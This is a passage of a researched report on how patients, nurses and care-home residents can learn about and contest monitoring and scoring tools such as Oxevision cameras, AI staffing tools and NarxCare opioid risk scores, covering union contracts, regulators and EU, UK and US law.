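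Essex Partnership, the trust at the centre of the dispute, admitted that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent", according to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial 'Spy Camera' Tech* (2026). In spring 2026 the NHS complaints ombudsman partly upheld a complaint from a patient known as Miss B. It found that the trust had not sought her consent, had given her too little information and had not turned the camera off when asked, according to Novara Media's *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts*. The campaign group Stop Oxevision says in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) that the trust had to pay her compensation. The trust now keeps the system off until a patient gives informed consent.

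The *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) sets out the different rules at other trusts. It comes from the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths among patients of Essex mental health services. Staff use seclusion rooms to isolate patients who may endanger others.

| Trust | Ordinary bedrooms | Seclusion rooms |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Most wards have stopped using it | On by default |
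| Oxford Health | Off until the patient agrees, but staff can override a patient who lacks capacity if they judge it in her best interests | Staff ask, but can go ahead without consent in defined circumstances |
| East London | Does not use it | Staff do not always ask, and a patient can opt out only if clinicians agree |

Patients thus have the least say over monitoring in seclusion rooms, which are also the hardest for them to leave. East London says it does not seek consent there because people in seclusion are often too distressed to discuss it, and trying could delay monitoring or upset them further. That is a fair reason to start without consent in an emergency, but a weaker reason never to ask once the patient is calmer.

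Requiring consent may also achieve little by itself. By October 2023, North East London's written procedure kept the system off in bedrooms by default and required patients to opt in. Yet the trust's own review in July 2025 found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Patients who want to be discharged may reasonably suspect that refusing consent will count against them.

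Objections from patients and staff have sometimes ended the monitoring. Oppenheim reports in *NHS must stop filming mental health patients in bedrooms* (2022) that Camden and Islington, a London trust, dropped a pilot on a women's unit after patients and staff complained that it was harming survivors of sexual abuse. The company offered to modify the system, but the trust decided that some patients would still feel uncomfortable.

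### Whether the cameras make wards safer

The evidence in favour of vision-based monitoring is limited. CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review of 68 documents and 11 interviews by the research firm SQW, found that most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study. In that study, self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% on wards with monitoring. One trust reported 26% less use of restraint in four intensive care units. However, some patients' accounts suggested that the technology could increase self-harm or change its form. Much of the material also came from people or organisations that already had a position on the technology.

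NHS England commissioned a separate systematic review, which concluded that the evidence did not support using surveillance technology on these wards to improve safety or care quality, or to reduce costs. Edwards reports in *Mental health services in Essex* that two statisticians who advised the Lampard Inquiry found "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision and similar systems.

The company told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients might have come to serious harm. This suggests that alerts are sometimes useful, but it does not show how many of those patients staff would have reached anyway, or how many others they missed because they were relying on the screen.

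The inquiry also heard that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them, according to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*. That number doesn't show whether the cameras made deaths more or less likely, because there is no comparison with similar patients who were not monitored. Muting an alert can leave a patient unprotected if staff don't also check on them in person. Elise Sebastian, aged 16, died after staff had muted her Oxevision alert and had not checked on her adequately. Staff in the Chinese nursing homes also switched off alarms, but they replaced them with in-person checks for residents who wandered at night.

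NHS England's principles reject blanket use of monitoring technology on a ward, require each patient's care plan to explain how to withdraw consent, and say that technology should never be a solution to low staffing. But NSUN, a network led by people who have used mental health services, objects that trusts do not have to follow them.

Responsibility is also divided. CQC inspects how hospitals use the technology, another agency regulates medical devices, and a third regulator covers personal data. The company told Channel 4 News that it supports explicit consent but does not tell hospitals how to use its product. Brenda Campbell, a lawyer for bereaved families, told the inquiry that no regulator had accepted responsibility for the system's use. The situation she described closely resembles the one in Liu and Liu, where no one claims the decision.

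EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that families' lawyers called on 20 October 2026 for Oxevision to be suspended across England. The week before, the company's head of patient safety had told the inquiry that the available evidence should not be read as proof that the system is ineffective or unsafe. That is correct, but a hospital that wants to film people in their bedrooms should have to show that filming helps. The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, was then considering whether to make interim recommendations.

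### Safety and the right to take risks

Nursing homes have a good case for some monitoring. A carer working alone on a corridor at night cannot check every room at once, and a resident who falls may lie on the floor for hours. A sensor could bring help sooner and let the carer leave sleeping residents undisturbed. It works less well if the home uses it to cut staff, because fewer people are free to answer the alerts.

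The opposing argument is that adults take risks for things they value, and should be able to keep doing so in a nursing home. Advocates for disabled people call this the dignity of risk. Suppose a woman walks to the bathroom alone on 300 nights a year, with a 1-in-500 chance of falling each time. She will fall 0.6 times a year on average. If a bed-exit alarm brings a carer every time and this prevents two-thirds of those falls, she will have 0.4 fewer falls a year but 300 interruptions, or 750 interruptions for each fall prevented. If one fall in ten causes a serious injury, preventing one such injury takes 7,500 interruptions.

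A resident who has already broken a hip might gladly give up some privacy at night for a fall alarm, while her neighbour might prefer the risk of falling. The home is likely to favour the alarm for both, because it has to answer to relatives and inspectors for a fall but rarely for 300 nights of lost privacy. It would be better for the home to ask each resident and record her answer. It would also need to protect carers who respect that answer if she later falls, because otherwise they have good reason to leave the alarm on.

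The right to take risks is a weaker argument when a psychiatric patient is in immediate danger of suicide, since the wish to die may be part of an illness that treatment can relieve. It also doesn't entitle anyone to endanger other people. But staff can often give patients a say in how they are kept safe. Oxford Health's *Easy Read* leaflet offers patients a choice at night between the camera and a check by staff. Patients are checked either way, and they can avoid the camera only if the ward has enough staff to come to their rooms.

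## How staff can contest a tool

In care homes and hospitals, the quick ways for staff to object to a tool usually affect only one resident or patient, while changing the tool or its rules can take months or years. A carer can turn off a bed alarm in seconds when a resident asks her to, but this changes only one night for that resident. If she wants the home to stop fitting alarms by default, she has to persuade managers who may never have met the resident.

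### From the bedside to the regulator

The table lists six routes staff can take, from quickest to slowest, and compares them on the conditions for contesting. It describes what is usual in US hospitals, but most entries can be better or worse depending on the employer's rules.

| Route | Notice of the tool | Reasons for its output | Standing | Power to change the result | Enough time | Protection from reprisal |
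|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override at the bedside | No | Rarely | If local rules allow it | Yes, for one patient | Yes | Depends on employer |
| Escalation to a senior clinician | No | Rarely | Yes | Usually, for one patient | If someone is free | Depends on employer |
| Incident report | No | Sometimes, afterwards | Yes | Only if managers act | Not for this patient | Some, by law |
| Seat on an AI committee | Yes | Often | Members only | If the committee can refuse a tool | Yes, before purchase | Depends on employer |
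| Union grievance | If the contract requires it | The union can request information | Staff under the contract | An arbitrator, within the contract | Rarely | Yes, by law |
| Complaint to a regulator | No | Sometimes, afterwards | Yes | Within the regulator's remit | Rarely | Some, by law |

A nurse can override a tool's output only if she sees it. Beebe could dispute a sepsis alert because it appeared on her screen, but a nurse whose ward is given one fewer colleague because of a low acuity score may never learn that a score was involved. She can also escalate only what she sees, and a senior doctor who agrees with her can change the patient's treatment but not the tool's alert threshold.

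Incident reports filed in a hospital's safety system can reveal a pattern. Ten reports from nurses who objected to giving fluids to dialysis patients are a good reason to rewrite the protocol, even if each objection alone would look like a disagreement between colleagues. The nurse who files a report usually can't make anyone act on it. US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to, but much of the software on a ward does not count as a device.

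Of these routes, only a committee seat reliably gives staff information before a tool arrives. Its value depends on whether the committee can refuse a purchase and whether nurses get paid time to prepare. California's hospital regulations require a similar committee for patient classification (acuity) systems. It must review the system's reliability at least once a year, and at least half its members must be registered nurses who provide direct care.

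A union grievance is a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract, and an outside arbitrator can settle it if the two sides can't. Arbitrators generally expect an employee who disputes an order to obey it and complain later, unless obeying would be dangerous. This rule works poorly in nursing, where the dispute is often about whether the order is dangerous. Winning a grievance a year later doesn't help a patient who was given harmful fluids. A contract that lets nurses use their own judgement is valuable mainly because it makes it legitimate for them to refuse the order.

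### What nurses have won in contracts

About 15,000 New York nurses went on strike on 12 January 2026. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), reports in *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026) that nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai settled after about a month. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar deal and stayed out until 21 February. NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) reports that nurses at 12 hospitals won safeguards against AI for the first time.

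The union's announcements name these safeguards but do not quote them. Schreiber (2026) quotes some of the wording in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, a World Socialist Web Site article that is hostile to the deal. Under the NewYork-Presbyterian contract, a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her clinical judgement. If "artificial intelligence technology directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", management and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts".

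The judgement clause would have helped Beebe, because a nurse who overrides an alert can cite it in her defence if her employer disciplines her. The clause lets nurses override an alert that is wrong every night, but it doesn't oblige the hospital to fix it. The clause on jobs is even weaker, because management can discuss job cuts in good faith and then make them.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on 26 October 2026, less than two weeks after 99% of those voting authorised a strike. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, the hospital's first agreement on AI protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. A ratio could be more useful than a promise of discussion, because an arbitrator can count nurses and patients. A ratio would do little for nurses whose work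 doesn't involve a set number of patients.

The earlier dispute over Clairvia, the acuity software at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, was about who would decide how much care a patient needs. Nurses demanded a written commitment that the bedside nurse would remain responsible for that decision, according to National Nurses United (2024). They were preparing to picket when management sent a memo giving licensed registered nurses the final say on a patient's nursing hours. Allysha Shin, the intensive-care nurse who had criticised the software, interprets the memo as giving her the right to insist that her patient needs a nurse to himself when Clairvia scores him lower.

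As the union summarises it, the memo is narrower than the demand. Many nurse managers are also licensed registered nurses, so a manager who has never seen the patient could arguably make the final decision. Management can also withdraw a memo more easily than a clause in a signed contract. Still, the memo gives nurses a substantial right, because acuity scores directly affect staffing.

### Judgement, inspection and veto

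The New York clause and the Keck memo let nurses depart from a tool's output but give them no say in whether the hospital uses the tool. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island won some say in that decision in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell hospital nurses reach tentative deal to avert strike* quotes the union as saying that nurses can examine any AI that might affect them and "make recommendations prior to and during" its introduction. This gives about 900 nurses notice and a chance to ask for reasons, but the hospital can reject their recommendations.

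A right to block AI goes much further. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to National Nurses United, the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. Mission did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment. The hospital belongs to HCA Healthcare, the company behind the Timpani scheduling software, so unions can apparently get even a large employer with its own AI programme to accept such a clause.

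A right to block new tools may not let staff withdraw one already in use. A tool that seemed acceptable at purchase can get a new threshold or model in an update a year later. A union with a veto over new AI would still need its contract to specify whether an update counts as new AI. UC Davis withdrew the BioButton sensor after its pilot, but the nurses' contract had entitled them only to a discussion.

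All these rights also depend on what counts as AI. Many acuity scores and fall-risk checklists are simple points tables, so an employer could argue that a clause on AI does not cover them. A clause covering any software used to recommend care, set staffing or replace nursing work would avoid much of that argument.

### The Montefiore layoffs

The New York safeguards soon came under strain at Montefiore, in the Bronx. When its utilization-review nurses returned from the strike, they had to start using a tool from the health-data company Datavant, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. These nurses read patients' charts and make the case for insurers to pay, including after a refusal. They assumed the tool was meant to clear a backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone.

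On 28 May Montefiore told all 12 nurses in the unit in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. Their union, NYSNA, says in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that the hospital was replacing them with AI-powered software, and a union leader at the hospital calls this a violation of the new contract. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

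Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". In the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, a spokesperson described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, said management had told staff that Datavant was not AI. She said they had also heard that somebody would click on the relevant parts of a chart to send them to the insurer, but not whether that would be a nurse or a machine. Truthdig reports that Datavant calls the product an AI platform on its website.

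Shuler writes in the Bronx Times article *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients* that the layoffs took effect on 1 September, later than the July date in the letters, and that two doctors and AI software replaced the nurses. Neither the union nor the hospital appears to have announced the result of any grievance.

Montefiore's nurses have their own contract, which may differ from NewYork-Presbyterian's. If its wording is similar, the hospital could deny that the program is AI, or argue that AI did not "directly" cause the job losses because they resulted from a reorganisation involving two doctors. If an arbitrator rejected both arguments, the hospital's duty would be to meet and discuss. The union's best case would then be that no proper discussion took place, as Shirley Aldebol, a city council member, alleged in July. If the union won, it might get talks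 but not get the jobs back.

The right to use clinical judgement would not help either, because it protects nurses who disagree with a recommendation, and these nurses no longer had any to judge. The layoffs also left patients with fewer staff to contest insurers' decisions. Shuler fears that software will drop complicated appeals. That is plausible, but the hospital loses money when a refusal stands, so it has a reason to keep pursuing strong cases. Neither side has published how many refusals Montefiore appealed, or had reversed, before and after the change.

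### How long enforcement takes

New York nurses' contract clauses on staffing are older and stronger than the reported AI clause, but enforcing them has been slow. According to NYSNA, the contracts won at Montefiore and Mount Sinai in 2023 included fast arbitration of staffing disputes and possible payments to nurses when a hospital fell short on staffing. The reported AI clause has no similar penalty.

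In February 2026 an arbitrator awarded almost $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024 (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). Schreiber says the hospital appealed and would not pay in the meantime. In an earlier case, the health system asked a federal court to overturn an award of more than $270,000, arguing that it had tried in good faith to hire staff and that the contract did not allow such a payment (Becker's Hospital Review, *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union*).

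At Brooklyn Methodist, another NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, nurses took a staffing dispute to arbitration in August 2024. Two years later, NYSNA (2026) said that the hospital's legal manoeuvres were still delaying the hearing. The nurses' new contract stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a tactic that had caused long delays, and protects their clinical judgement from AI. The arbitration change may protect that judgement as much as the AI clause does, because a nurse who faces discipline now gets little help from a right if she must wait two years for a hearing.

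Most American nurses do not belong to a union and have no such contract to enforce.

### Legal protection and professional duty

US labour law protects private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two nurses who jointly complain that an acuity score leaves them short of staff would normally be protected. Supervisors do not have this protection, and the labour board has treated some charge nurses as supervisors. If staff have a union, the employer may also have to bargain over a tool before introducing it. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026), written for employers, warns that technology that materially affects working conditions could trigger this duty.

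State laws add protection for individuals. California forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care, and presumes retaliation if the hospital punishes them within 120 days of the complaint. Because the law protects complaints rather than clinical decisions, it clearly covers a nurse who reports a bad sepsis alert, but less clearly covers one who skips the blood test.

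Texas law comes closer to protecting the decision. A nurse there who believes that an instruction would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a review by a committee of her peers. If she asks in good faith before acting, the law bars her employer from punishing her for the request. Texas also protects nurses who refuse an instruction that would break the rules of their profession, provided they explain why. Neither protection mentions AI, but both can apply to a protocol triggered by an AI alert, because the protocol is still an instruction from the employer.

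The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems are being phased in, requires that human overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse such a system's output. Organisations that use a high-risk system must give its overseers the necessary training and authority, but they also choose who the overseers are. A hospital could name a senior doctor and leave the nurse who receives the system's alerts with no more power than before.

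Professional regulators expect staff to object when patients are at risk. Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council requires nurses to raise safety concerns and escalate them if necessary. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be able to justify following an AI recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. But hospital software often prompts for a reason only when a clinician departs from its advice, so clinicians can easily neglect to justify following it. A nurse's regulator can also require her to object when her employer gives her no power to act on the objection, which is another case of accountability-authority asymmetry.

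Many staff doubt that objecting is safe or useful, so they may not use even a good procedure. Fewer than half of the nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI. In England's 2024 NHS Staff Survey, which asked about concerns of any kind, about 62% of staff felt safe speaking up and about half were confident that their organisation would deal with the problem.

### The employers' case for limits

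Employers have good reasons not to let every nurse and doctor depart from a tool at will. Standard protocols exist partly because, without them, clinicians treat similar patients differently, and some patients die as a result. New York began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared the state with four others that had no such rule and found that sepsis deaths fell further in New York. Its death rate was about three percentage points lower than it would have been if it had followed the other states' trend. Australian officials also argued for consistency when they removed assessors' power to override their tool.

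A union veto could do harm too. If CONCERN really cuts hospital deaths by anything like the reported amount, a year's delay over contract terms would lead to avoidable deaths. Jenn Standfest, the chief nursing officer at Munson Hospital in Michigan, said in Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026) that AI is aimed at paperwork and difficult decisions, which both contribute to burnout. LRI Online describes AI as the latest issue that unions use to recruit members and win easy concessions, and says that doctors are happier when software takes their notes. That is probably true of many doctors, but it is little evidence of how nurses feel when software decides how many colleagues they will have.

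The New York evidence supports having a protocol and is compatible with exceptions like the one Hart insisted on. A hospital can let the bedside nurse pause an instruction, require her to call a doctor within minutes, and have clinicians review a sample of cases afterwards. The sample should include cases where staff followed the tool, so that those who disagree with it aren't the only ones scrutinized. The nurse would have authority for the few minutes when her knowledge matters most, and the review would also expose a nurse who ignores alerts out of habit.

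The Los Angeles Times article *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026) quotes Kaiser Permanente's assurance that AI "does not replace human assessment and care". If employers mean this, a clause protecting clinical judgement restricts them little. A promise not to cut jobs, or a veto over purchases, restricts them much more, which may be why the New York nurses got firmer language on judgement than on jobs.

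### Involving staff earlier

Many disputes would be easier to settle before a hospital buys a tool. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University who studies AI in hospitals, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers and purchasing staff often choose the technology and hand it down to nurses. Munson's nurses negotiated over AI before the hospital had bought any diagnostic or note-taking AI for nursing, and their union said the tentative contract of June 2026 included guardrails.

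Staff know things about the data that a purchasing team may miss. James Walker, a nurse on Munson's bargaining committee, gave the example of a badly fitted blood-pressure cuff whose reading goes into the record without anyone checking it. A model that performed well on past records could still give a false warning from that reading. A nurse who helped plan the system might ask for a step to confirm abnormal values.

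Staff can also spot problems with who receives a tool's output. Kaiser uses AI to sort patients' messages, and says that regional staff resolve about a third of them before they reach a doctor. According to National Nurses United, messages that do not go to a doctor go to a medical assistant, who decides whether a nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a charge nurse in Napa, California, objected that medical assistants have no training in judging urgency, and said that nurses should review the messages first. Kaiser could make that change without altering the model.

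The evidence that involving staff improves care is mostly indirect. Neither the interviews about Sepsis Watch at Duke nor the study of Chinese nursing homes can show whether patients or residents did better. The Chinese care workers could fix troublesome alarms because engineers were available and managers let them change the settings. A nurse who sits on a committee but has no engineer to call and no say over the settings would have a harder time getting the same alarm fixed.

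## What patients and residents can find out and challenge

Unlike nurses, who can see a sepsis alert they disagree with, patients often learn that software played a part in their care only if somebody mentions it. Elizabeth Amirault, who has had chronic pain for years, found out in August 2022 at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, while waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls telling a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain, and he answered, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Clinicians had refused her the opioid Percocet before, but nobody had mentioned a score.

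As she remembers it, he gave the score as the reason for his caution, and she had to work out how to dispute it. He may have had other reasons.

### How the scores work

Nearly every US state keeps a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and clinicians must often check it before prescribing. The check can save lives, because a patient who gets opioids from one doctor and sedatives from another may be in danger without either doctor knowing. Bamboo Health makes NarxCare, which turns these records into graphs and scores. The company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it.

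The method for the Narx Score appears in Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023). The software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, the longest being two years. It ranks each count from 0 to 99 against other people in the state's database, averages the ranks across the four periods, and weights the results. The company's sample patient comes out like this:

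| Factor | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The software then appends the number of active prescriptions, here 2, as the last digit, so the clinician sees 632. Only about 1% of people score 600 or more.

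The Narx Score is a weighted average that anyone with the ranking tables could work out by hand. NarxCare also shows an Overdose Risk Score, which comes from a statistical model trained on the records of people who died of accidental overdoses. For the first version, Bamboo Health reports that 75% of the people the model flagged had died (its precision), and that the model flagged 57% of those who died and cleared 81% of those who did not. These figures are consistent only if about half the people in the test had died, whereas about 1% had died in the training data. At that rate, about 3 of every 100 people the model flagged would have died.

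The model did much worse on records from a second state, where it flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not. Bamboo Health points out that this sample was small and that illegal opioids, which are not in pharmacy records, had become a much larger cause of death. The company says a second version performs better.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Bamboo Health's opioid risk model from its published description and got a precision of only 1% to 32% (*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*). This is weaker evidence against the company than it seems. About 1% of patients had the outcome in one of their datasets and about 11% in the other, so a model exactly as good as Bamboo Health reports would have had a precision of about 3% in the first and 27% in the second. The researchers also had to predict different outcomes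 from the company's, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction, and they do not claim that the company's figures are wrong.

### Where a challenge stops

Notice is the first of the six conditions for contesting, and Amirault got it by chance. Minnesota pharmacies must tell patients that they report prescriptions to the state, but they can do this with a sign on the wall. Patients learn about the database this way, but not that a clinician has looked at a score. They can also ask for a log of who has opened their record, according to the Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Patients Rights regarding Privacy and Disclosure*.

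Next she needs reasons. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can ask their state for the prescription records behind it. The Oregon Health Authority provides a free copy to anyone who sends a form and photo identification. Minnesota's is also free, but the patient must have the form notarised. The Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *General Program FAQ* lists the minimum contents, such as the drug, date, quantity, prescriber and pharmacy, but these do not include a risk score. A patient can count her prescribers from these records, but she can't turn the count into a score without her state's ranking tables.

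A patient can dispute a wrong entry. If a pharmacy recorded a dog's sedative as hers, in Minnesota she could ask the pharmacy to correct it, and in Oregon she could ask the state. But Amirault believed that her illness, her operations and her various doctors counted against her, and all of those entries could be accurate. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* explains that the software calculates scores the same way for everyone and that a patient's doctor cannot correct them. Even if the software ignored prescribers, the sample patient's score would fall only from 63 to 61.

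The attempt stops at the fourth condition, a reviewer with power to change the result, because that power is split up:

| Who | What they can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician who refused | The refusal | The records or the score |
| The pharmacy that reported the data | A wrong entry | The refusal |
| The state programme | Wrong entries, in some states | The refusal |
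| Bamboo Health | The formula | The records or the refusal |

Bamboo Health advises patients to raise a refusal with the clinician, and says that nobody should use its scores as the sole justification for refusing medicine. It also suggests complaining to the state programme or medical board, but disciplining a doctor months later doesn't relieve the patient's pain. Only the clinician who refused can quickly reverse the decision, and he may see refusal as safer for himself if he knows of cases like Lesly Pompy's. Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, believes that data systems helped bring about the case against him. Police raided his office in 2016 over his prescribing, and he lost his licence and faced criminal charges before a jury acquitted him in 2023. Warnings also seem to affect pharmacists. *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, by Picco, Xia and colleagues,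 reports a randomised experiment with written cases in which alerts from a prescription-monitoring system meaningfully changed how likely pharmacists were to supply the drugs.

A second opinion can make matters worse. If another doctor prescribes the medicine and the patient collects it from a different pharmacy, the new prescriber and the new pharmacy on her record can each raise her score.

She also has little time. Amirault was in pain that day, and correcting a record means sending forms and waiting. A patient who has taken opioids for years risks withdrawal, depression and suicide if a clinician suddenly cuts her off. As for reprisal, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that some practices have dismissed patients because of monitoring data. A patient who argues about a score also risks looking as if she is seeking drugs.

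A non-profit group petitioned the FDA to take the NarxCare software off the market. The FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, though Inside Health Policy reports that the agency promised to investigate. Wang and colleagues argue that the FDA's own guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a condition as a device function, yet NarxCare has reached clinics without the review that devices get before sale.

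### What the law gives a patient

Laws on automated decisions mostly cover software that makes the decision itself. NarxCare, like most clinical tools, formally only advises, and the main rules differ considerably in whether they apply to such a tool.

| Rule | Covers a tool that only advises a clinician? | What a patient gets | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Possibly, if the clinician relies on it heavily | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a right to contest | 2018 |
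| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if the tool is high-risk | Nothing directly, but makers must build in human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for uses the Act lists | Notice that the system is in use | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for uses the Act lists | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 on paper |
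| California AB 3030 | No | Notice of AI-written clinical messages and a way to reach a person | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, for diagnosis and treatment recommendations | Notice | September 2025 |
| UK automated-decision rules | Only if no person is meaningfully involved | Information, human intervention, a right to contest | February 2026 |
| UK duty of candour (England) | Yes, if it contributed to serious harm | An account of what happened and an apology | 2014 |

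Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, and the restriction is tighter for decisions based on health data. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of a credit agency's score. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally made the decision. The ruling weakened the argument that only the lender had decided, and a hospital might similarly argue that a clinician made the decision. By the court's reasoning, a clinician who says he can't prescribe because the score is too high looks much like the lender, unlike one who examines the patient and weighs the score with everything else. NarxCare has no customers outside the US, and how far courts will extend a ruling about credit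 to clinical tools is uncertain.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said that such a customer is entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used her data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A pain patient would learn from such an explanation whether a wrong entry had affected the result.

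The AI Act would cover more advisory tools, but most of the relevant rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, eligibility for public health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. Most diagnostic software is instead regulated as a medical device, and the rights to notice and explanation in Articles 26 and 86 do not cover it.

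It is unclear when patients can start using Article 86 to get an explanation. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 but postpones the sections that define high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a patient who asked for an explanation now would probably face an argument about whether any system is covered yet. Systems already on the market may stay exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* describes a duty already in force to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This helps patients who use a chatbot, but it doesn't cover cases where a doctor reads a score from an AI system.

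American disclosure laws give patients little beyond notice, and those in California and Texas do not oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. California's AB 3030 covers messages about a patient's clinical information written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. It would not have applied to Amirault, because a Narx Score is not a generated message and Amirault heard about it from a person. Texas goes further by requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, to tell the patient. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health-care providers to disclose AI by the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, though its wording concerns patients who interact with the AI. Even in Texas, a clinic could argue that a weighted average like the Narx Score is not AI.

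Nursing-home residents in the US have a stronger general right, because federal rules let them complain about their care without reprisal and require the home to try to resolve the complaint promptly. These rules do not mention AI, so they apply whether or not a bed sensor counts as AI, and even if it only advises staff. A resident still has to know that the sensor prompts the nightly visits, and one with dementia may need someone else to complain for her.

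Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and keeps tighter limits on decisions based on health data. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, so a clinician's glance at a patient's notes might be enough to take a score outside the rules, depending on how they read "meaningful".

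Under the duty of candour, hospitals and care homes in England must tell a patient or resident about a serious safety incident, explain what they know and apologise. The duty covers advice as well as decisions, but only after such an incident. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, imagine a woman of 58 whom triage software rates as low-risk for sepsis because her heart medicine has kept her pulse down. She develops septic shock. The hospital can tell her what happened but not why the software discounted her confusion, because the vendor will not disclose how it weights symptoms. The duty would rarely help a patient refused pain relief, because it would apply only if the refusal led to sufficiently serious harm.

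### Whether patients want to know, and what they do

In a 2023 national survey of US adults, cited by Liu and Liu, 62.7% rated it "very true" that it is important to be notified about AI in their care. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, in which about 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Both surveys predate much of the AI now in clinics, so opinions may have changed.

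How much patients are told seems to affect what they agree to. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of AI scribes at a New York health system. Of 103 patients, 82% were willing to consent when given brief information, but only 55% when given full details of the software's features, data storage and the companies involved. The sample is small and the study measured willingness, not what patients did at later visits, but the result suggests that a clinic can get a high consent rate by telling patients little.

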